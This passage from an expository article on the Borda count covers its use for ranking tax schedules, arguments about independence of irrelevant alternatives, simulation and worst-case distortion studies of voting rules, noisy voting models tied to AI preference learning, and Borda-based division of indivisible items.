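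Borda scores need a finite list of options, and the number of possible tax schedules is infinite. Ivanov therefore allowed at most four income brackets. Each bracket's marginal rate, the tax on each extra dollar, had to be one of 17 values between −200% and 90%, and bracket boundaries could fall at only 12 points in the distribution of earning power. He ranked the schedules for 14 representative earners and weighted each earner by the share of the population they represented. A schedule's score from each earner was the number of schedules that earner liked less, minus the number they liked more. Without ties, this score falls by two points per place, so its steps are equal, like those of the usual Borda score.

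| Elasticity of labor supply | Payment to someone with no earnings | Marginal rate on the highest incomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $7,708 | 70% |
| 0.5 | $5,620 | 50% |
| 1 | $3,823 | 40% |

All the marginal rates in the winning schedules are positive, so none of them subsidizes low wages as the US Earned Income Tax Credit does. The average tax rate rises with income when the elasticity is 0.25 or 0.5. When the elasticity is 1, the average rate is almost flat, at around 30%, for incomes between about $33,000 and $926,000.

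Ivanov repeated the calculations with four other menus of schedules and found mostly the same patterns. His comparison with a utilitarian standard was less robust. In the main analysis, the utilitarian schedules paid more to people without earnings than the Borda schedules did, for example $7,305 rather than $5,620 at an elasticity of 0.5. But when schedules had at most three brackets, the Borda payment at that elasticity was slightly larger. Ivanov therefore has little confidence in the comparison, and he calls even his main findings only indicative.

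### How evenly the points fall

If a voter's Borda score for the winner measures the voter's satisfaction, we can also ask how equally an election satisfies people. One measure of this is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone is equally satisfied and approaches 1 when one person has all the satisfaction. Darmann, Eckert and Klamler (2024) used it to compare Borda with plurality in *A Comparison of Social Welfare Functions Using the Gini Coefficient*, which they published in 2025 as *Rank Information and Inequality in Social Welfare Functions*.

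In the five-voter election, the plurality winner a gives the voters 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0 points, for a Gini coefficient of 0.40. The Borda winner b gives them 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, for a coefficient of 0.17. Klamler reports in *Borda vs. Plurality Rule*, a summary of the 2025 article, that with three candidates the Borda winner generally has the lower coefficient. It also does with exactly three voters, as long as plurality produces a clear winner.

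With four or more candidates, the plurality winner can give a more equal distribution of utility than the Borda winner. Suppose ten voters rank a, b, c and d. Four rank a first and six rank a third, while three rank b first, five rank b second and two rank b last. Then a wins under plurality, but b can win under Borda with 19 points to a's 18, if c and d get 11 and 12. The Gini coefficient is 0.28 if b wins and 0.27 if a wins, because the two voters who rank b last get zero utility from b.

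These coefficients depend on whether Borda scores start at 0 or 1, which doesn't affect who wins. Starting at 1 lowers the coefficients in the five-voter election from 0.40 and 0.17 to 0.22 and 0.10. A Gini coefficient requires a meaningful zero, and a ranking doesn't provide one.

### Adding and removing options

The most common objection to Borda totals is that they depend on which candidates are running. With all three candidates on the ballot, b wins the five-voter election by 7 points to 6. Without c, a wins by 3 to 2, although no voter has changed their ranking of a and b.

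Every voter ranks c immediately below b, so c is in effect a slightly worse copy of b and has little relevance to the choice between a and b. Its only effect on the contest is to widen the gap between b and a on the two bca ballots from one point to two. Each further copy of b would add another two points to b's lead. The supporters of a could respond with copies of a, each worth three points because a has three supporters, and the two sides would then compete to add candidates to the ballot.

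The same trick works for almost any option. If, for each rival, at least one voter prefers b to it, then adding enough copies of b just below b on every ballot will make b the Borda winner. A welfare standard should not depend on how many inferior versions of a policy are listed.

One remedy is to remove every option that all voters consider worse than some other option. Chebotarev and Shamis report a theorem by Richelson that plurality is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, equal treatment of voters and consistency and whose winner never changes when such options are removed, so the remedy requires ignoring everything below first place. Borda's rule meets the weaker condition that an option everyone ranks last never affects the result among the others.

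Ivanov left out duplicate tax schedules, which would lead everyone to earn and consume the same amounts as another schedule, because including them could have changed the winner. He also left out schedules that raise more money than the government needs and burn the surplus. He argues that economic models always omit pointless options, such as destroying all the bridges or printing the same tax form in blue and in green. This is reasonable for tax schedules, but in the five-voter election, omitting c as pointless would decide the winner.

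#### Arrow's condition and Maskin's weaker one

Borda violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that this condition requires society's ranking of two alternatives to depend only on how individuals rank those two, whereas Borda's ranking can also depend on where individuals place other options. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, no method can meet this condition, turn every set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking, respect unanimous preferences and avoid having a dictator.

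In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues that the condition is too strict. In his example, 45% of voters rank x first, z second and y last, and the other 55% rank y first, x second and z last. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, x beats y by 245 points to 210 per hundred voters. If the 45% move z to the bottom, y beats x by 255 to 245. This reversal violates Arrow's condition, but Maskin thinks it may be justified because where the 45% rank z is evidence of how strongly they prefer x to y.

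Maskin's argument assumes only that an outside observer has no reason to expect one alternative to be better than another. With three alternatives, x and y are a person's best and worst options if z lies between them in that person's ranking, and neighbors otherwise. The expected utility gap between x and y is therefore larger when z lies between them, whatever the distribution of utilities. Maskin's modified condition allows for this by requiring society to rank x and y the same way in two profiles only if each person ranks them in the same order in both, with the same number of alternatives between them.

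The weaker condition still rules out one kind of spoiler. Maskin defines a spoiler as a candidate who, by moving from last place on every ballot to first place on some of them, reverses the order of two others. A candidate in first or last place is never between two others, so this can't happen under his condition. But c changes the winner in the five-voter election without being a spoiler by this definition, because nobody ranks c first.

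The inference about strength of preference is also weaker in that election, because if we know that c is a copy of b, we learn nothing from its place between b and a about how much the bca voters prefer b to a. Maskin replies that society adopts a rule before it knows which alternatives will come up, so it can't treat any of them as special. This is a good defense of a standing election rule but a weaker one of Ivanov's tax calculations, where the economist already knows all the alternatives.

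Maskin also proves that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies his condition and several milder ones that almost all voting methods meet. The rule must accept every possible ranking, treat all voters equally and all alternatives equally, break a tie when support for one of the tied alternatives rises, and not change its result abruptly when the profile changes slightly. The last condition is that if several separate groups of voters produce the same social ranking without ties, the alternative at the top must also come top when the groups combine. This is much weaker than Young's consistency, but the theorem fails without it. Maskin describes a rule devised by Gabriel Gendler that satisfies all the other conditions and stays close to Borda, but weights some preferences up to a sixth more than others. Gendler's *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) concerns such rules.

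Maskin's proof treats the electorate as a continuum, and he leaves open how far the result extends to a finite number of voters. The proof also assumes that nobody is indifferent between two alternatives, though taxpayers often are. Ivanov (2021), in *The Borda Count with Weak Preference*, extends the theorem to allow indifference by adding a symmetry axiom.

### One scale for everybody

The other main objection is that Borda totals compare people's preferences without any evidence of how strong those preferences are. The gap between a person's first and last choices is always worth m − 1 points, whether that person is passionate or almost indifferent. One person's two-place preference always offsets two other people's opposing one-place preferences.

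Maskin's conditions together imply this rate of exchange, though none of them refers to such comparisons. Suppose a third of the voters rank abc, a third cab and a third bca. All three candidates tie by symmetry. Two thirds of the voters place a one step above b, and the remaining third place b two steps above a. Since a and b tie, each two-step preference must count as much as two one-step preferences. In the five-voter election, the two two-step preferences for b therefore outweigh the three one-step preferences for a, by 4 to 3.

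The equal steps between ranks come from the requirement to treat voters alike, not from evidence about the voters. If the three abc voters care much more about the result than the two bca voters do, a may have the higher total utility, but b still wins.

Defenders can reply, as Borda did, that all voters are equal, so nobody should gain influence by having stronger feelings. Majority rule also fixes a rate of exchange, because it counts every preference between a and b equally, however many places separate them. Strength of preference is also hard to measure. Maskin points out that we can check whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but that no similar test shows how much they prefer it. Lotteries reveal attitudes to risk rather than strength of preference, and people who know that strong feelings count have a reason to exaggerate.

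These replies are convincing for elections, where voters are entitled to an equal say, but less so for welfare. The economist David Pearce argues in *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) that it was a mistake to impose Arrow's independence condition on ethical judgments, because welfare economics has to be about what people feel. That supports Borda against Arrow, but it also counts against relying only on rankings when there is evidence of how people feel. In Ivanov's calculations, a step down the ranking counts the same whether a poor family loses its heating or a rich one loses a second vacation. He accepts that policymakers may want to use introspection or what people say to give strong preferences more weight than Borda scores allow.

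## Comparing voting rules by welfare

Ivanov ranked tax schedules by their Borda totals. Researchers also grade voting rules this way, by simulating thousands of elections and counting the Borda points of the candidates that each rule elects. Others assign each simulated voter a hidden utility for each candidate, apply the rules to the rankings alone, and add up the voters' utilities for the winner. Other rules can beat Borda's rule in the second kind of study but not in the first, where Borda points are the measure of welfare. Both groups report their results as "welfare" or "efficiency", so it is easy to cite one kind of result as if it were the other.

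### Borda points as the yardstick

Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, define the Borda welfare of an election result as the winner's Borda total, as a percentage of the total for a candidate whom everyone ranks first:

Borda welfare = 100 × (winner's Borda total) / (n(m − 1)).

In the five-voter election, where three people rank abc and two rank bca, the highest possible total is 10 points. Electing b gives 7 points, a Borda welfare of 70, and electing a gives 6 points, a Borda welfare of 60. Ianovski and colleagues build two more measures from the same points, also expressed as percentages of the maximum. Rawls welfare, their name for the egalitarian measure, is the score from the voter who likes the winner least, which is 50 for b and 0 for a. Nash welfare is the nth root of the product of the n voters' scores, which is 66 for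 b and 0 for a.

With sincere voters, Borda's rule maximizes Borda welfare by definition, because it elects the candidate with the most points and Borda welfare is the same point total. Ranking first on this measure is therefore not evidence for the rule, and anyone who doubts that the points measure welfare has the same reason to doubt the comparison. Those who accept the points can still use Borda welfare to measure how far other rules fall short of the maximum. They can also use it to study what happens under Borda's rule when voters misreport their rankings, because welfare is still calculated from their true preferences.

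If one of the three abc voters writes acb instead, b loses a point and ties with a at 6. Ianovski and colleagues break ties alphabetically, so a wins. The voter gets their favorite, but Borda welfare falls from 70 to 60.

### What one strategic voter can do

Ianovski and colleagues simulated this kind of manipulation for 15 scoring rules and nine ways of generating rankings. For each combination, they generated 10,000 elections and compared the average welfare of the winner when all voters were sincere with the average when one voter chose the best possible ballot, knowing everyone else's. This knowledge is less realistic in a national election than in the small panels they had in mind, where someone can find out how colleagues plan to rank job candidates.

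Seven of the nine settings had ten voters and between 3 and 100 candidates, with rankings drawn from standard models. Under impartial culture, all rankings are equally likely. In a Euclidean model, voters and candidates have random positions in a space of one or more dimensions, and voters prefer closer candidates. In a Mallows model, each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of one true order, and a dispersion parameter between 0 and 1 sets the amount of noise. The mixed version has two true orders, and about half the voters follow each.

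The table shows which rule gave the highest Borda welfare with a strategic voter and more than ten candidates. k-Borda gives k points to the top place, k − 1 to the next and so on, and 0 to every place below k. Geometric scores with parameter 1.2 give each place 1.2 times the points of the place below.

| Source of the rankings | Best rule with one strategic voter |
|---|---|
| Impartial culture | Borda up to about 25 candidates, then (m/2)-Borda |
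| Euclidean, 1 or 2 dimensions | Borda up to about 12 candidates, then (m/2)-approval |
| Euclidean, 5 dimensions | (m/2)-Borda, then (m/4)-approval above about 95 candidates |
| Mallows, dispersion 0.8 | Geometric scores with parameter 1.2 |
| Mallows, dispersion 0.5 | Convex geometric scores or plurality |
| Mixed Mallows | (m/2)-Borda, then (m/4)-approval above about 30 candidates |

When one voter in ten is strategic, Borda's rule usually no longer achieves the highest welfare as measured by Borda scores. The reason depends on the model. In the Euclidean models, candidates near the center are in the top half of most ballots, so (m/2)-approval gives them a lead that one voter can't overturn. The strategic voter can only affect which central candidate wins. In the Mallows models, voters agree about the best few candidates, and convex scores turn that agreement into a large lead.

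Concave rules lost the most welfare to manipulation. Their largest steps are near the bottom, so ranking a popular rival last greatly lowers its score. With five candidates, the most concave geometric rule in the study scores the places 0.94, 0.88, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. This rule comes close to maximizing Rawls welfare when voters are sincere, but with a strategic voter it remained the best rule for Rawls welfare only under impartial culture. Borda's rule lost a noticeable amount of welfare, though much less than the concave rules. Convex geometric rules lost little but had poor welfare to begin with, except in the Mallows models. Manipulation often raised welfare under plurality, but plurality was usually still the worst rule.

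The two remaining settings were based on real rankings. One used a model fitted to 5,000 people's preferences over ten kinds of sushi, and every rule converged on fatty tuna as the number of voters grew. The other used judges' rankings from a skating competition with 30 competitors, one of whom was clearly the best and wins under every reasonable rule if the judges are sincere. Convex geometric rules were safe from a single strategic judge once there were about ten judges, while Borda's rule needed about 50. Under the concave rules, one judge could still force a worse result even when there were 100 judges.

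Under Borda's rule, sincere voting already elects the candidate with the highest Borda welfare, so strategic voting cannot raise it, and the simulations could only measure the size of the loss. An earlier study by Lu and colleagues, which Ianovski and colleagues review, suggests that the loss can be small even with a group of manipulators. Lu and colleagues simulated voters modeled on ballots from the Dublin West constituency and gave the manipulators only partial information about them. The group was often very likely to change the result under Borda's rule, but the sincere voters never lost more than 5% of their utility. A group is more likely to succeed with a candidate who already has broad support, and electing such a candidate does little harm.

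Manipulation can raise welfare when welfare is measured by hidden utilities. Aki Lehtinen simulated voters who had numerical utilities for three candidates and noisy information about how others would vote. Strategic voting made Borda's rule more likely to elect the candidate with the highest total utility. Under plurality, the chance rose from about 35% to as much as 95%. The more strongly a voter prefers a to b, the more reason they have to misreport their ranking to help a, so misreporting carries some information about how much people care. In the five-voter election, an abc voter who buries b may do so because b is nearly worthless to them. If so, a's victory may raise total utility, although Borda welfare falls by ten points.

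### Hidden utility as the yardstick

Weber's effectiveness figures, which assume uniform utilities and a very large electorate, were an early example of the second kind of grading. In the early 1980s, R. F. Bordley and Samuel Merrill used computer simulations to study more realistic electorates.

Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, judged each rule by how often it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and by how much utility its winner gives voters. Like Weber's measure, his second one sets the average candidate at 0% and the best at 100%. But Merrill first put each voter's utilities on a common scale, so that voters with stronger feelings did not count for more. With two candidates, majority rule therefore scores 100% rather than Weber's 81.65%.

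Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reproduces Merrill's figures for five candidates. In the random society, voters' utilities for different candidates are unrelated. In the spatial models, voters and candidates have positions on two issues, and voters prefer candidates with positions closer to their own.

| Rule | Random society | Spatial, candidates as spread out as voters | Spatial, candidates half as spread out |
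|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 70% | 64% | −1% |
| Runoff between the top two | 81% | 86% | 28% |
| Hare (instant runoff) | 82% | 88% | 40% |
| Coombs | 87% | 96% | 92% |
| Approval | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| Black | 93% | 97% | 96% |
| Borda | 95% | 98% | 97% |

Hare repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, and Coombs the one with the most last places. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Borda's rule came first or tied for first in all nine electorates that Accurate Democracy lists, with scores from 95% to 99%. Merrill's measure does not use Borda points, so its definition did not guarantee this result.

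Plurality's −1% means its winner was slightly worse than a candidate chosen at random. When most candidates are moderates, they split the moderate vote, and a candidate toward one edge can win with the votes on that side. Borda's rule avoids this problem because voters who rank one moderate first usually rank the other moderates next.

Bordley's simulations, published in 1983, used somewhat different assumptions. Accurate Democracy summarizes his graphs as showing that Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a candidate wins, was usually a little less efficient than Borda and better than approval voting. Both authors therefore found that Condorcet-style rules come close to Borda on utility. Yet the candidate with the highest utility is often not the Condorcet winner. In a repeat of Merrill's random-society simulation with endolith's software library elsim, the two were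 the same candidate in 78.4% of the five-candidate elections that had a Condorcet winner. Borda's rule elected the Condorcet winner in 85.9% of those elections, more often than a rule that always chose the highest-utility candidate would have.

The percentages exaggerate the differences in utility. If the best candidate has an average utility of 60, a random candidate 50 and a rule's winner 59, the rule scores 90%, though voters get over 98% of the highest possible utility. Boutilier and colleagues instead divided the best candidate's total utility by the winner's. They simulated 1,000 elections with uniform utilities for each of several election sizes. For Borda's rule, the average ratio was well below 1.01, and the ratio never exceeded 1.1 in any election.

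Boutilier and colleagues also tested Borda on real ratings, which don't have to follow a convenient distribution. About 50,000 people had rated the same eight jokes on a continuous scale from −10 to 10. The researchers treated the ratings as utilities and divided most of the people into 406 electorates of 100. They used other electorates from the same data to find the scoring rule that gives the highest total utility. Its scores from first place to last were 0.25, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0, so it treated the six jokes between the favorite and the least favorite almost equally. These scores are very different from Borda's, but both rules had average ratios below 1.009 on the 406 electorates. The learned rule did slightly worse than Borda because it had fitted some quirks of its training data. A rule that gives a point to each voter's top three jokes had an average ratio of 1.011.

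This is good evidence that the exact spacing of the scores matters little in a group of a hundred people with ordinary disagreements about jokes. It is weaker evidence about elections with strategic voters. In Anna Bassi's laboratory elections, also reviewed by Ianovski and colleagues, five people chose among four candidates for money and could misreport their preferences. Plurality produced higher total payoffs than Borda or approval voting.

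### The worst case

All these averages depend on how the researchers choose the voters. Distortion, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006, instead measures how bad a result could be, given only the rankings. For one profile, it is the best alternative's total utility divided by the winner's, with the utilities chosen to make this ratio as large as the rankings allow. A rule's distortion is the largest such ratio over all profiles. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best alternative, and a distortion of 3 means that the winner might provide only a third of the best alternative's total utility.

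The measure usually assumes that each voter's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. Without this assumption, a single voter could care a million times more than everyone else, and no voting rule could identify that voter from rankings alone.

Borda's rule has no finite distortion under this assumption. Three voters who rank four candidates abcd, cbda and dbac are enough to show this.

| | a | b | c | d |
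|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from abcd | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from cbda | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Points from dbac | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Borda total | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Everyone ranks b second, so b wins by two points. But if each voter cares only about their favorite, b is worth nothing to anyone, while a, c and d are each worth 1 in total. If each voter instead gives 0.999 to their favorite and 0.001 to b, the best alternative has 333 times b's total utility, and smaller values for b make the ratio as large as we like.

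With n voters and m candidates, plurality's distortion is at most m². At least n/m voters rank the plurality winner first, and each gives it a utility of at least 1/m because a voter's utilities add up to 1. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m², while no candidate's total can exceed n. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, point out that no deterministic rule can achieve a lower order of magnitude. They see a tension here because plurality ignores most of each ranking and is vulnerable to spoilers, yet its distortion is bounded and that of Borda and Copeland is not.

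In the five-voter election, b has the higher expected utility if utilities are uniform, but a cautious chooser would pick a because its worst-case ratio is lower. If b wins, the worst case is that the three abc voters care only about a and the two bca voters are indifferent among all three candidates. The total utility is then 3 + 2/3 for a and 2/3 for b, a ratio of 5.5. If a wins, the worst case is that the abc voters are indifferent and the bca voters care only about b. The total is then 3 for b and 1 for a, a ratio of 3.

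### Choosing by lottery, and the harmonic scores

Randomized rules can have a distortion below m², because no single choice of utilities makes all the candidates they might pick bad. Boutilier and colleagues proved that even these rules have a distortion of at least √m/3 on some profiles. Suppose the voters are divided into √m equal groups, each with a different favorite. Whatever probabilities the rule uses, at least one group's favorite wins with a probability of at most 1/√m. The bound follows when that group's voters care only about their favorite and all the other voters are indifferent among all the candidates.

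With 100 candidates and 100 voters, the voters form ten groups of ten. The neglected favorite gets a utility of 10 from its own group and 0.9 from the other voters, for a total of 10.9, and every other candidate gets at most 0.9. If the rule picks the neglected favorite with probability 0.1, the expected total utility of the winner is at most 0.1 × 10.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.9. The ratio of the best total utility to the expected one is therefore at least about 5.7.

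The harmonic scores, which Boutilier and colleagues introduced, almost reach this limit. They give 1/k points for place k, so a first place earns 1 point and a third place earns 1/3. These scores follow from the assumption that each voter's utilities add up to 1. If a voter ranks a candidate third, the two candidates above it must be worth at least as much to that voter, so it can be worth at most 1/3. A candidate's harmonic total is therefore the highest total utility that the rankings allow.

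The rule tosses a coin. On heads, it picks a candidate uniformly at random, and on tails, it picks one with probability proportional to its harmonic total. If the best candidate has a high harmonic total, the second method picks it often enough. If its total is low, its welfare must also be low, so a random candidate is not much worse. Boutilier and colleagues balanced the two cases and showed that the distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)). A more complicated rule narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds to a factor that is tiny for any realistic number of candidates.

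For the three voters above, the harmonic totals are 1.58 each for a, c and d, and 1.5 for b, so b, the Borda winner, comes last. The lottery picks b 24.5% of the time. If each voter cares only about their favorite, b is worthless, and the lottery's expected utility is 0.755, for a ratio of about 1.3. Borda's ratio is infinite because it elects b.

Harmonic scores are limits on what a utility could be, chosen to protect against the worst case, so their steep convexity near the top is not evidence that people's utilities are convex. Borda scores are averages under an assumption about which utilities are likely. In the joke experiment, where the utilities were not chosen adversarially, the two sets of scores performed about equally well.

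### Distances instead of utilities

Borda's distortion becomes finite in the metric setting, where voters and candidates are points in a shared space and each voter ranks candidates from nearest to farthest. Distortion is then the winner's total distance from the voters divided by the smallest total for any candidate. With m candidates, Borda's distortion is at most 2m − 1.

To see why, let w be the Borda winner, x the candidate with the smallest total distance, and D the distance between them. A voter who prefers w gives it at most m − 1 points more than x, and a voter who prefers x gives x at least one point more than w. So w can win only if at least n/m of the n voters prefer it. Each of these voters is closer to w than to x, and so is at least D/2 from x, which makes x's total distance at least nD/(2m). Electing w instead of x adds at most D for each of the other voters, or at most n(m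 − 1)D/m in all. This is at most 2(m − 1) times x's total distance, so w's total distance is at most 2m − 1 times x's.

An example with four candidates comes close to the limit of 7. On a street one kilometer long, x lives at one end and w and two others live at the other. Of 100 voters, 74 live next door to x and rank x first and w second. The other 26 live just past the middle, on w's side, and rank w first and x last. Candidate w wins the Borda count by 226 points to 222, but the voters' distances to w add up to about 87 km, and their distances to x to about 13 km, a ratio of 6.7.

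The limit exists because the voters who prefer w can't be close to x, so x can't be nearly perfect for everyone. The earlier model has no similar link between different voters' utilities. But a limit that grows with the number of candidates is still poor. Alipour and Goyal note that Copeland does much better than Borda in the metric setting, and that a rule called plurality veto has a distortion of 3, the lowest possible for a rule that doesn't use chance. In plurality veto, each voter gives a token to their favorite candidate. The voters then take turns removing one token from the remaining candidate they like least, and the last candidate with a token wins.

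### How noise in the votes helps Borda

The three-voter example depends on every voter putting a worthless candidate second. A voter who finds b, c and d equally worthless has no reason to always rank b above the others. If their order is partly random, b will sometimes be second, third or last.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied elections of this kind in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), because developers train language models on comparisons made by people who disagree, and the standard training method amounts to Borda's rule when nothing else constrains the model. Alipour and Goyal built on their work, with full rankings in place of single comparisons. Utilities are between 0 and 1 in both models. If a voter's utilities for x and y are u(x) and u(y), the probability of ranking x above y is

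1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number β measures how closely votes follow utilities. Rankings are erratic when β is low, but when it is high they almost always reflect even small differences in utility.

| Difference in utility | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 62% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 | 73% | 99% | almost 100% |

Now suppose that a large electorate has three equal groups, who care only about a, c and d respectively, and that β = 5. Against each rival, b gets half the votes of the two groups that don't care about that rival, and almost none from the third. b averages about 1.0 Borda points per voter, and each of the others about 1.66. The problem therefore doesn't arise here, because b comes last instead of first.

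Noise in voters' rankings makes vote shares reflect how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Without noise, a voter who barely prefers x to y casts the same vote as one who strongly prefers x, but noise makes the first voter's choice close to random, and over many voters such choices cancel out. If the probability of ranking x above y rose linearly with the difference in utility, each candidate's expected Borda total would rise linearly with its total utility, and Borda's rule would pick the candidate with the highest total utility in any large enough electorate. The real curve is S-shaped and flattens out for large differences, so some distortion remains.

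Alipour and Goyal proved that, as the electorate grows, the distortion of Borda's rule is at most

β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This upper limit on the distortion is about 2.2 for β = 1, 5.1 for β = 5 and 10 for β = 10, and it doesn't depend on the number of candidates. The earlier upper limit from Gölz and colleagues grew with β². They had also shown that the distortion is at least close to β when β is large, so the new limit is nearly exact for large β.

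The proof compares the Borda winner w and the best candidate x with an imaginary candidate who has zero utility for every voter. The S-curve is never steeper than β/4, so w's utility can add only a limited amount to its vote share against each rival. x's utility must add at least a certain amount against any rival worse than x. If w beats x head to head, a simpler argument gives half the limit above. Otherwise, w has to make up the difference against the remaining candidates.

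A Borda winner must have at least an average Borda score, so if those candidates are on average at least half as good as x, then w needs a fair amount of utility. If they are worse, x does well against them, and w has to do equally well. In both cases, the two bounds on the curve imply that x has at most the stated multiple of w's utility.

Copeland's rule has the same upper limit on distortion as Borda, so its advantage in the metric setting disappears. Plurality does worse, because noise does not prevent vote-splitting. If a small minority cares only about w and everyone else likes all the other candidates equally, the majority divides its first places among many candidates. With m candidates, w can then win with the support of little more than two in every m voters. With 100 candidates and β = 10, plurality's distortion can be almost 49, against about 10 for Borda. Plurality veto also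 gets worse as the number of candidates grows. Maximal lotteries, a lottery rule, has half of Borda's limit, and Gölz and colleagues proved that no rule can do better if it rarely elects a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest.

The guarantee weakens as β grows and votes become more accurate. In the limit, voters report every tiny preference faithfully, and Borda's distortion is unbounded again. The result also requires a large electorate and noise of roughly this form. If all voters list equally worthless candidates in ballot order, their arbitrary rankings don't cancel out, and the candidate at the top of the ballot collects points from people who don't care about it.

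Alipour and Goyal raise another difficulty. Voters in the model respond to differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio. If x is worth 0.1 to everyone and w is worth 0.001, x is a hundred times better by the ratio, but the difference is so small that with β = 5 about 38% of voters still prefer w. Adding 1 to every utility would leave every vote in the model unchanged, but no candidate could then be more than twice as good as another. Distortion therefore depends on a meaningful zero of utility, which cannot be determined from the rankings or the noise.

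## Dividing several items with Borda scores

To divide several items with Borda scores, each person ranks the individual items, and the value of a bundle to that person is the sum of its items' scores. This additivity rules out items that complement or replace each other, but it makes ranking much easier. With ten indivisible items, a person sorting by pairwise comparison needs about 25 comparisons to rank the items, but about 9,000 to rank all 1,024 possible bundles. Each extra item more than doubles the work of ranking the bundles.

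In 2002 Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe proposed a procedure that asks people to rank all the bundles of items. In *Proportional Borda allocations* (2016), Darmann and Klamler object that people may be unable to rank them all even when there are only a few items, and that the best division is hard to compute from such rankings.

Even if utility is additive, a ranking of single items determines only some comparisons between bundles. Someone who ranks four items abcd prefers {a, c} to {b, d}, because they prefer a to b and c to d. But they could prefer either {a, d} or {b, c}. Some researchers use only the comparisons that hold for every additive utility that fits the ranking. Baumeister and colleagues call that approach cautious but not very decisive. Borda scores make any two bundles comparable.

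### Helping the worst-off person

In *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Brams, Edelman and Fishburn (2003) used equally spaced points as surrogate utilities and studied two goals. Under maxsum, the aim is the highest point total. Equimax, which is the same as leximin, gives priority to the worst-off person.

Both goals can conflict with avoiding envy, as an example from their earlier article *Paradoxes of Fair Division* (2001) shows. Ann ranks six items abcdef, Ben ranks them efbadc and Cara ranks them cfedab. If each gets two items, three divisions are efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

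| Ann / Ben / Cara | Borda scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ab / ef / cd | 11, 11, 9 | 31 |
| ab / de / cf | 11, 8, 11 | 30 |
| ad / be / cf | 9, 10, 11 | 30 |

The division ab / ef / cd has the highest total of any division and is also the best by equimax. But only ad / be / cf is certain to be free of envy whatever people's exact utilities are. Under ab / ef / cd, Cara has her first and fourth choices, while Ben has her second and third. Both bundles have a Borda score of 9 for Cara, so by that measure she does not envy Ben. But if she likes e and f almost as much as c, and d hardly at all, she would prefer Ben's bundle.

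This problem seems to be uncommon. Another way to help the worst-off person is to ignore points and make the lowest-ranked item that anyone receives as high as possible in its owner's ranking. Brams and King (2005), in *Efficient Fair Division*, compared the two approaches by computer. Divisions that were best by lowest rank often led to envy, while those that maximized the lowest Borda total rarely did. A likely reason is that the Borda total counts every item in a bundle, not just the worst one. The approaches can disagree even when there are only two people. Brams, Kilgour and Klamler, in *Maximin Envy-Free Division of Indivisible Items*, show that a division can be free of envy, or best by lowest rank, without maximizing the lower Borda total.

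### A family of rules

Baumeister and colleagues generalized these ideas by defining a rule for each pairing of a score function, which need not be Borda's, with a way to combine people's scores. They studied combining scores by sum, minimum and leximin. Each rule selects the division with the best combined score.

Suppose Ann and Cara both rank five items abcde, and Ben ranks them bcdea. The table shows the best divisions by Borda scores under three measures, including Nash welfare, the product of the scores.

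| Measure | Ann / Ben / Cara | Borda scores | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | a / bcde / nothing | 5, 14, 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Leximin | a / ce / bd | 5, 6, 6 | 17 | 180 |
| Nash welfare | a / ce / bd | 5, 6, 6 | 17 | 180 |
| Nash welfare (tie) | a / cde / b | 5, 9, 4 | 18 | 180 |

The sum is the easiest to maximize, because additivity lets us assign the items one at a time, each to whoever ranks it highest. Ben ranks b, c, d and e higher than the others do, so he gets all four. Ann and Cara tie for a, and whoever loses the tie gets nothing. Maximizing the minimum or using leximin prevents this, but lowers the total by two points. The leximin division and one that gives Ben three items tie for the highest product.

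These numbers may be far from anyone's real utilities, as Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge. In the leximin division, Ann counts as the worst-off person because she has only one item, a. But if a is a house and the other items are furniture, she is by far the best off. In *Scoring Rules for the Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, an earlier version of their work, Baumeister and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to rank items than to give numbers, and that rules based on reported numbers have to assume that one person's numbers are comparable with another's. But Borda scores also compare people, by giving everyone the same scale, which weakens the second argument.

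Scoring rules have two other defenses. They are simple, and people are more likely to accept a rule they can understand. A reviewer also suggested that such a rule makes a division look fair or beneficial to outsiders. This is a more modest goal than real fairness, but rankings can support it. An observer who knows only the rankings would see that Cara did badly in the division with the highest sum.

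### Computing the best division

Finding the division that maximizes the lowest individual score is much harder than finding the one that maximizes the total score. With Borda scores, maximizing the lowest score is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems that have no known fast method.

An anonymous reviewer gave Baumeister and colleagues the proof, which turns any instance of a puzzle about triples into a question about dividing items. The puzzle is to decide whether we can choose triples from a given collection so that together they contain every element exactly once.

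Suppose three people rank eight items. Everyone ranks x and y first and second, then their own favorite triple from the other six items, then the remaining three. With scores from 8 down to 1, x and y together are worth 8 + 7 = 15 to everyone, and each person's favorite triple is worth 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 to that person.

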